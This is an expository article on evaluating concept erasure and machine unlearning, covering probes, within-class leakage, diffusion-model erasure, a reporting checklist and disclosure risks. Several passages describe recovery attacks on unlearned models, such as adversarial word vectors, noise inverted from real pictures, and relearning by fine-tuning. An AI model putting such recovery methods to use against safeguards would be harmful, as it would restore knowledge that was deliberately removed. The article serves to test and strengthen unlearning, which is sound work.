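A bound limits how far a curve can go, but it doesn't show how close any method gets to that limit. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) say in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that researchers had overlooked the full trade-off between utility and erasure because they usually evaluate only the finished result.

Their method, Obliviator, works in rounds. Each round trains a small neural network to reduce the statistical dependence between the vectors and the unwanted concept, using a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence. The network is also trained to keep the new vectors strongly related to the original ones and, if task labels are available, to the task. A second step then rearranges the vectors so that the next network can find useful information more easily, without making the concept easier to detect.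 Every round produces a set of vectors to test, so the number of rounds is the strength setting.

Akbari and colleagues try to recover the concept from each set with ten probes and report the highest accuracy. The probes are a two-layer neural network trained from three random starts and seven versions of a nonlinear classifier called a support vector machine. In one experiment with a simpler eraser, the neural networks' accuracy fell to chance, but a support vector machine still predicted the concept with about 80% accuracy. When the researchers condensed the vectors into fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The original vectors still contained the concept, but the networks had been hard to train on them.

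The Obliviator experiments used three datasets. Bias in Bios contains real biographies of people in 28 professions, and the concept to erase is gender. The other two contain tweets, and the concept to erase is race, inferred from dialect. The task in one is to predict sentiment, and in the other to predict whether the tweet mentions another user. With vectors from BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier method on each dataset still left the probes' accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance. With BERT's unmodified vectors, the gap was 8 to 12 points. Obliviator reduced the probes' accuracy to about chance in every case, and its task accuracy was higher than that of the earlier methods at every level of erasure.

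Erasure slows as probe accuracy approaches chance. With unmodified BERT vectors and no task labels, the probes' accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 70% in 22 seconds. Reaching chance took about eight minutes, and accuracy was below 60% for two-thirds of that time.

Another experiment varied how strongly race and sentiment were linked in the tweets. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives sentiment accuracy before erasure and at three levels of probe accuracy on race.

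| Happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | Race probe at 75% | Race probe at 65% | Race probe at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Nearly complete erasure lowers task performance by less than one point when sentiment and race are not linked, but by almost 15 points when the link is strongest. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which biases the method's estimate of the true dependence. The flipping example suggests a second reason, that part of what predicts sentiment in these tweets also predicts race. In either case, a method's curve depends on how closely the task and the concept are linked, so a report should state the strength of that link.

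Newer models gave better trade-off curves. Given DeepSeek vectors and the task labels, Obliviator erased gender from the biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting profession. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link. This is probably true of much of the trade-off, but where profession and gender are associated, erasing gender perfectly must reduce accuracy on profession, whichever model produced the vectors.

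According to the paper's appendix, the curves show the worst of three runs, although the main text mentions five. Either way, error bars would be more informative.

### Concepts hidden overall but readable within a class

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a hospital that shares vectors made from chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The vectors may also show whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. The 19,237 images came from a hospital in New Zealand.

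Pneumothorax appeared in 88.1% of the images with a tube and 10.9% of those without, so the diagnosis alone is a good clue to whether an image has a tube. He et al. score attacks by the probability that they rank a random image with a tube above a random image without one, where 0.5 is chance. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis scores 0.5 + (0.881 − 0.109)/2, or 0.886.

After LEACE, the vectors passed two common checks. In the first, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 when trained and tested on the images the hospital had used to fit LEACE. This was inevitable because LEACE makes the group averages equal on those images, so the best linear probe gives every image the same score and every comparison is a tie. The result confirms that the software works but is no evidence of privacy. In the second check, the strongest attack on new images scored 0.804, below the 0.886 available from the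 diagnosis, so the vectors seemed to add nothing.

He and colleagues then tested the attack separately among patients with the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis could not help the attack. The table shows the results on new patients. TC-LEACE, their version of LEACE, equalizes the averages within each diagnosis group instead of overall.

| Measure | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
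| Tube, strongest attack on all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, strongest attack within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, linear attack within a diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE lowered the within-diagnosis score only from 0.870 to 0.771, so the vectors still revealed a good deal about treatment.

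The example of the nurses and surgeons shows why even a linear attack can work within a class. After LEACE, every female nurse has the value 0.7 and every male nurse 1.3, so knowing that a person is a nurse is enough to infer their gender from the value. If women and men in the same profession had equal averages, women overall would average higher, because most of them are nurses. LEACE has to create a gap within each profession to cancel that difference. He et al. prove more generally that when the task and the concept are associated, no vectors can linearly guard the concept both overall and within each class while keeping a linear signal for the task.

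The adjustment also harms performance on the task. Female nurses and male surgeons make up 80% of the biographies, and LEACE shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.4, so a linear classifier will confuse them more often if the data has any noise. In the X-rays, about three-quarters of the linear classifier's performance loss came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one. TC-LEACE avoided most of that loss with about the same leakage within a diagnosis.

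In the first row of the table, the extra success under TC-LEACE compared with LEACE comes mainly from the link between tubes and diagnoses, which the hospital accepts when it shares vectors for diagnosing pneumothorax. That row alone would make TC-LEACE look less private. An employer might not accept the equivalent link between profession and gender. If it wants hiring scores to be unrelated to gender, it has to remove that link too, so the overall figure matters.

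### What a report on altered vectors needs

The report should include results for the eraser and the probes on people whose data was not used to fit either. He and colleagues also applied LEACE to photographs of celebrities, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. The linear probe again scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On new people, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model that produced the vectors. The guarantee is known not to extend to new data, and *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), an earlier theory paper, left to future work the question of what guardedness on a finite dataset guarantees.

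Nonlinear probes made a much larger difference, averaging 0.86 to 0.90 on the same photographs. With only linear probes, evaluators would have reported a nearly intact concept as almost erased. Because a single kind of probe can fail for reasons unrelated to erasure, evaluators should use several kinds and plot the highest score at each point on the curve.

Results within each task class matter most when the task and the concept are closely linked. For the celebrities, whose attributes were mostly weakly linked, the overall and within-class scores differed by only about 0.003 on average. In an extreme case, the overall score can miss all the remaining information about the concept. The eraser that reached Chowdhury and colleagues' bound in the nurse example hides gender perfectly from anyone who sees only its output. But the output shows whether each person works in the more common profession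 for their gender, so anyone who also knows the profession can determine the gender with certainty.

He and colleagues recommend giving the score for each class, because an average can hide a class in which the attack works well. Some classes will be small, so the report should include the counts and a confidence interval. In their X-ray tests, for example, each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. The report should also show what an attacker could infer from the task label alone, which serves much the same purpose as the retrained reference in unlearning.

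### Recovery and retained quality in image generators

For an image generator, the evaluator asks for pictures and checks whether the erased concept appears. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) has the altered model draw the concept 100 times and reports the share of pictures in which an automatic detector finds it. Other papers use a CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. A low score for "Snoopy" suggests that Snoopy is gone, but a blurred or broken picture would also score low.

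A prompt can produce an erased concept without naming it. If the erased concept is a horse, a request for a jockey at a racetrack may still produce one. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark with 13 measures, found that existing methods handle such indirect requests poorly, as well as concepts that look like the erased one. An attacker with the model's weights can also search for an artificial word vector that brings the concept back, or start generation from noise computed backward from a real picture of it. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that methods that work well against text prompts largely fail against these two attacks, and that the concept reappears more than 90% of the time when the attacker has full access to the model.

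To measure retained quality, researchers usually generate images from a standard set of everyday captions, then check how well the images match the captions or how much their overall statistics differ from those of reference images. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that the CLIP score on such captions mainly reflects general usability, and adds a test of related concepts, such as whether a model that can't draw guns can still draw cameras. *TILDE* (2026) likewise predicts that damage is most likely on harmless prompts close to the erased concept.

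### Thirteen methods and their related concepts

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested that damage for 13 methods. They erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time, from a version of Stable Diffusion, then used an automatic classifier to label pictures from four kinds of prompt. The table shows averages for six of the methods, and its last two columns are percentages of the original model's success.

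| Method | Concept appears when named | Concept appears from indirect prompts | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| UCE | 19.4% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 17.4% | 24.5% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| SLD | 0.4% | 0.5% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
| RECE | 0.6% | 3.0% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
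| STEREO | 0.2% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

None of the 13 methods kept more than 80% of the related concepts while suppressing the target in more than 90% of direct requests. Measuring retention only on unrelated concepts would have made the methods look much better. AdvUnlearn kept 99.4% of the unrelated concepts but lost over a quarter of the related ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap inside the model. They estimate κ, the share of the target's internal representations that other concepts also occupy, and prove that

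γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target, γ is how far the erasure moves the representations of other concepts on average, and L is how sensitive the pictures are to that movement. Stronger erasure or greater overlap therefore forces more movement. The measured damage at least follows this pattern in direction. STEREO kept 32% of the related concepts for castles, where the estimated overlap is 0.27, and 2% for dogs, where it is 0.89. With five more targets and four methods, the average fell only from 65% to 59% as overlap rose.

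One reason to doubt that the whole loss is unavoidable is the choice of related concepts. Those for dogs include puppies and Labradors, and those for horses include mares and foals. A model that has forgotten dogs should not draw Labradors, so some of the loss is successful erasure. Castles, which have the lowest overlap, are compared with palaces and fortresses, which are different things. Evaluators should decide which related concepts belong to the target before they count the losses.

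The second is that some methods are simply worse than others. SLD leaks less than STEREO under indirect prompts and keeps three times as many related concepts, so STEREO's losses can't all be a necessary result of strong erasure.

### Single points and sudden changes

Wang and colleagues call for joint reporting of erasure and retention, but they too test each method at one setting. The comparison tables in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) also give single results, with a CLIP score for each erased concept and a separate score for how well a method preserves other concepts. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares results for 10, 50 and 100 erased celebrities, which varies the number of concepts erased rather than how strongly each one is erased. Erasure itself is not always too slow for a sweep of strengths. The orthogonal method removes 100 concepts in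 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor, although generating and checking the pictures takes longer.

Results are hard to reconcile when each paper reports only a single point. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that SAeUron erased its targets in 100% of tests but cut the CLIP score for general prompts from 25.75 to 14.07. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SAeUron suppressed the target in only 78% of direct requests. The targets differed, and the strength settings may have too, but neither paper has a curve showing how much of the gap comes from the settings. STEREO appears to do little damage in the first paper, with a CLIP score of 24.74, but it lost most of the related concepts in the second. The general score may not reflect that damage, much as MMLU doesn't for language models.

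A sweep needs closely spaced settings, because erasure in text-to-image models can happen all at once. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) mixed the weights of the original and erased models in different proportions. Over most of the range, a classifier still recognized the target in nearly 100% of the pictures, and then its accuracy suddenly fell to 0%. The same kind of mixing gave smooth control over language models, but in image models it may produce almost no partial erasure. The drop came at a different point for each concept, so a curve averaged over many concepts would look smooth even if no single concept was ever half erased.

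## What a joint report must contain

The checklist below covers what a developer should publish after naming the attackers, choosing two measures and testing a range of suppression strengths. It is a proposal based on the practices described so far, and nobody has adopted it as a standard. The second column lists the minimum readers need to interpret a result. The third lists desirable additions that a small research group may not have the resources for.

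| Item | Minimum | Desirable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The records, questions or behavior to remove, and what counts as a leak | A second, independent set of questions | One set of questions can miss knowledge that another finds |
| Attackers | The access, knowledge and budget of each, including one stronger than ordinary questions | Attackers who know the unlearning method | A recovery figure means little without an attacker |
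| Measures | One for recovery and one for capability, with the original model's scores, the zero point and the lowest acceptable capability | Several tiers of capability; the same attacks on a retrained reference | Readers need to know what 0% and 100% stand for |
| Strength and tuning | The settings varied, their ranges, and the number of models evaluated per method | Equal search effort for every method | A badly tuned method looks worse than it is |
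| Operating points | Both measures for every version, as numbers | The models themselves, where this is safe | Readers may have different limits |
| Recovery | A figure for each attacker at each point, with the highest marked | Figures for the worst-protected records | An average can hide the strongest attack |
| Uncertainty | The number of questions and an interval for each figure | Several training seeds; new questions for the chosen points | Small differences may be chance |
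| Release rule | The limit on recovery and how the developer chose among the versions that met it | Publication of the rule before the final tests | A developer could otherwise fit the limit to a favorite model |
| Gaps | The attackers and uses that nobody tested, listed apart from failed tests | A plan to test later versions | A blank could mean a pass or no test |

A report on concept erasure also needs scores within each task class and a measure of the link between the task and the concept.

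### Precedents

Xu, Du and colleagues set out the closest precedent, a list of reporting requirements, in their September 2026 survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They ask researchers to declare thresholds and attack budgets before testing, specify which model versions they tested and with what access, and record uncertainty. They also propose two coverage figures, the percentage of declared attack routes that were tested and the percentage of declared routes that the model passed. If researchers declare five routes and test four, and the model passes three, the figures are 80% and 60%. The requirements don't include a sweep of strength settings.

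Other papers already supply individual items. *EvoMU* (2026) reports forgetting and utility scores for a grid of SimNPO settings, so readers can plot the frontier themselves. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) lists how many candidate settings each method got, with 12 for plain fine-tuning and 36 for two competing methods. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) scores each method's robustness by the most successful recovery attack instead of the average.

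Printing the search grids also lets readers check claims that methods were tuned equally. Dorna and colleagues write that every method got 27 tuning trials, but the grids in their appendix differ slightly in size, with 27 combinations for five of the methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 for GradDiff and IdkNLL.

Competitions can make reporting more uniform. Dorna and colleagues took their ranking procedure from a 2025 unlearning challenge at SemEval, a series of language processing competitions. The procedure combines several kinds of measures into one score, but a future challenge could require five versions of each entry and publish all of them. Medicine has an older model, the CONSORT checklist, first published in 1996, which lists what reports of randomized trials should include, such as the outcomes the researchers chose in advance.

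### The checklist filled in

Suppose a company must remove a former customer's files from a model that its other customers can fine-tune. It has tried the invented methods A and B at five strengths each, with the results given earlier. The table below shows the completed checklist for B4, the version it chose.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | 200 questions about the former customer's files; any correct answer is a leak |
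| Attackers | One tries eight kinds of prompt on each question. The other fine-tunes the model for 16 steps on 128 unrelated examples, then asks the questions directly |
| Measures | Recovery is the share of questions answered correctly (original model 98%, retrained reference 4% under both attacks). Capability is the score on other customers' tasks as a share of the original's, and must be at least 80% |
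| Strength and tuning | Five learning rates per method, from almost no change to heavy damage; 20 models per method evaluated to find that range |
| Operating points | All ten, in a table and a downloadable file |
| Recovery | 30% by prompts and 39% after fine-tuning, so the highest is 39% |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval of 33–46% for the highest figure, from 200 questions; one training run per version |
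| Release rule | The most capable version whose highest recovery is below 50%, counting the upper end of the interval |
| Gaps | No tests against someone who holds the weights or an older copy of the model; no questions in other languages |

B3 keeps 91% of the original's capability, five points more than B4, but a test of 200 questions is too small to show that it meets the release rule's 50% limit on recovery. Fine-tuning recovers 48% from B3, with an interval from 41% to 55%. The company would need about 2,400 questions to show that a recovery of 48% is really below 50%, and one customer's files are unlikely to supply that many.

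Most decision-makers won't read the whole report. A summary for them could be as short as this:

> Version B4 meets the company's limit. A customer who fine-tunes it can get correct answers to about 39% of the questions about the deleted files (plausible range 33–46%), compared with 4% for a model that never saw the files. It keeps 86% of the original model's performance on other customers' work. If the company stopped offering fine-tuning, it could release version A3 instead, which keeps 94% of that performance and from which someone using only prompts can get correct answers to 25% of the questions. Nobody has tested either version against an attacker who holds the weights.

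An abstract or product page can state the claim in one line: "B4 keeps 86% of the original's capability, and fine-tuning it for 16 steps recovers 39% of the target."

### Auditing a paper with one point per method

Readers can still learn something from papers that don't supply these items, as most published papers don't. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues compared ten methods on a privacy benchmark for models that read images. Their main table has one version of each method. The table below shows five of the ten, along with the original model and the retrained reference. Higher is better in every column.

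| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness to attack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Retrained reference | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| GD | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 |
| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.630 |
| MANU | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.758 | 0.627 |
| GA | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 |

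An auditor should look at the two reference rows first. The original model still knows everything it was supposed to forget, yet its forgetting score is only 0.009 below that of a model that never saw the material. The score therefore barely distinguishes a model that knows the material from one that doesn't, and MANU scores even lower than the original. Although the original model reveals the knowledge without an attack, it scores higher on robustness than four of the ten unlearned models and higher overall than three of them.

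The next step is to check whether one model dominates another. If more forgetting is always better, GD dominates NPO. If the goal is to match the retrained reference, MIP-Editor dominates NPO, because its forgetting score is 0.021 from the reference's, compared with 0.053 for NPO. This NPO model is therefore a poor choice among the ten under either goal. GD ties for first place overall, but MIP-Editor dominates it too if the goal is to match the reference.

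These conclusions are about ten particular models. The table can't show whether GD is a better method than NPO, since a gentler or harsher NPO model might have done better. It also can't show whether GA is useless or merely had too harsh a setting. Chen and colleagues chose each version before running the attacks, so a version they rejected might have resisted the attacks better. An auditor could put these questions to them:

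- What did each method score at the other settings in the search?
- Which single attack recovered the most from each model, and how much did it recover?
- Would the same versions have won if the attacks had counted in the selection?
- How much do the scores change with a new training seed?
- Why does the original model score almost as well on forgetting as the retrained reference?

Auditors can answer some questions themselves if researchers release their models. Dorna and colleagues released more than 450 models, including all the unlearned ones from their comparison, so anyone with a GPU can run a new attack on them.

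### The cost of a full report

Running two methods at five settings with three seeds each produces 30 models. Testing each model against four attackers takes 120 attack runs. If unlearning and evaluating one model takes half an hour and running one attack takes ten minutes, the models take 15 hours and the attacks take 20. Attacks in which a second model writes and revises the prompts would take longer. Dorna and colleagues report a turnaround of 15 minutes per experiment for a 1-billion-parameter model on a single processor.

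Researchers have often already produced models at many operating points while tuning their methods. Dorna and colleagues searched grids containing 199 combinations of settings, and their main table shows eight results. Publishing the scores from every tuning run would give readers a rough frontier with almost no extra work.

A two-stage design reduces the number of attack runs. The researcher runs an attack that takes little compute on every model, then runs the more compute-intensive attacks only on the models that resisted it. In the invented example, a prompt attack would rule out every version of B, so the other three attackers would test only the 15 models made with A. This takes 75 attack runs instead of 120. But it discards every version from which fine-tuning recovers less than 50%, so the company would wrongly conclude that neither method could meet its limit.

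Reducing the number of seeds is safer than reducing the number of attacks. The researcher can first make one model at each of the ten settings and run all four attacks on each, for 40 runs. In a second stage, two more seeds for the three settings closest to the limit (B2, B3 and B4) add six models and 24 runs. This makes 16 models and 64 attack runs, about half as many as the full design requires. An unlucky first run could still exclude a good setting, but this is less likely when the second stage includes settings on both sides of the limit.

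Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, show that a simple test of forgetting can miss much of what a model still knows. They used three methods to make models forget Elon Musk, and picked the version of each that forgot the most without losing too much fluency. They then asked these models multiple-choice questions that described Musk without naming him, keeping only those the original model had answered correctly. After unlearning with NPO, the overlap between a Qwen model's answers to direct questions and the correct answers had fallen from 0.31 to 0.11. Yet the model answered 65% of the indirect questions correctly, and on 92% of them it wrote Musk's name in its reasoning.

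When Maharjan and Liu tracked the models through training, this naming declined only as a model collapsed. Testing more versions from the same runs would therefore probably not have produced a better model, but the tracking showed that the runs contained no good version to choose, which results from one selected version can't show.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attacks the model saved after each pass over the data and compares methods at points where they had forgotten similar amounts before the attack. This prevents a method from looking robust simply because it had already forgotten more.

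Researchers also need to check a model's capability before they credit it with resisting relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for a variant of it. The models that regained little included some whose general abilities had already collapsed.

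### Large models

The developer of a very large model may be unable to make even 16 versions of it. They could instead sweep the settings on a smaller model from the same family, then test three or four settings on the large one. The small model can show roughly where the curve bends, but its best setting may not be the best for the large model. In *UnAct*, the best value of one method's main setting was 8, 15 and 50 on three sets of images, so even a change of data can shift the best value substantially.

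The retrained reference usually takes more compute than any other item in the report, but some settings can be chosen without it. *UnAct* gives a rule for doing this, and in eight of nine cases the rule picked the same setting as a comparison with a retrained model. The rule works because an image classifier retrained without a class never predicts that class, so its score on the class is known in advance. A retrained language model's score on open questions is harder to predict, since the model may guess some answers correctly.

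### Gaming the checklist

A developer could fill in every item and still mislead readers, most easily by running an attack that doesn't work. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares versions of an attack that retrains the model on a mixture of forget and retain data. The attack recovered nothing from any model when it used SGD, a standard training algorithm, and severely damaged every model's general abilities when it used another. A developer who reported only the SGD result could claim perfect resistance. The paper treats an attack setting as uninformative if no method's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10, and every report could apply a similar test.

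An attack can also be strong enough to teach the target facts from scratch. After ten passes over the same mixture, extraction strength was 0.999 for RMU and 0.752 for FRP, the most resistant of the three methods compared. The mixture contains the forget set, so that much training would probably teach the facts even to a model that had never seen them. Several of the paper's tests include the same attack on the retrained reference, which shows how much of the gain is new learning.

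Coverage figures are easy to inflate. Suppose a report tests nine kinds of prompt but no fine-tuning. Coverage is 90% if each kind of prompt counts as a separate attacker, but only 50% if all the prompts count as one. Xu and colleagues warn that comparisons need a common way of dividing the attack routes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls for a standard classification of attackers, which would help.

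Developers may also quote only their best numbers. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, the PALU method scored 93.0% for forgetting and 87.1% for resistance to the strongest recovery attack, but the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks fell to half that of the original model. A one-line claim should therefore always include the loss of capability.

### Publishing details that help attackers

A statistical agency that publishes its noise level, λ², helps both honest users and attackers. Suppose λ² is 1 in the earlier example with 200 people and a variance of 1. A researcher who uses the noisy variable to predict something else will estimate a slope half as steep as it should be. If the agency publishes λ², the researcher can correct this by doubling the slope.

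An attacker who knows that the target is at the 99th percentile can make a similar correction. Subtracting λ² from the variance of the released values gives an estimate of the true variance, and from that the attacker can calculate the 99th percentile of the original data. For normally distributed data, the mean squared error of this guess is about

(σ² + λ²)/n + z²(σ² + λ²)²/(2nσ²)

This is 0.064 in the example, so publishing λ² raises the risk from 0.94 to about 16. To bring the risk back below the limit of 5, the agency would have to raise λ² to about 2.7, which would reduce utility from 100 to about 54.

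However, secrecy may not prevent this attack. Duncan and colleagues point out that an attacker who has worked with similar data may already know roughly what the true variance is, and can then estimate λ² from the spread of the released values.

In 2010 the US Census Bureau kept secret how it swapped records, and many users didn't realize that it had altered the data. For the 2020 census it published the source code. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, written mostly by the bureau's own staff, argues for publication, partly because it lets outsiders find errors. Researchers once found mistakes in how agencies had protected earlier datasets, but only because they could compare several sources on the same population.

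*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* recommends testing unlearned models against attackers who know the unlearning procedure, much as the census paper recommends for agencies. A developer who has done this loses little by publishing the method and its settings, because the recovery figures already reflect attacks by people who know both.

Other materials are more dangerous to release. Publishing successful prompts would save an attacker the work of finding them, and a forget set about pathogens is hazardous in itself. The weights of gently unlearned versions are also a risk. If the company in the example released A1 alongside B4, anyone could recover 70% of the target from A1 with prompts alone. The company can instead publish the scores for all ten versions, keep every model except B4 private, and let an independent evaluator check the figures.
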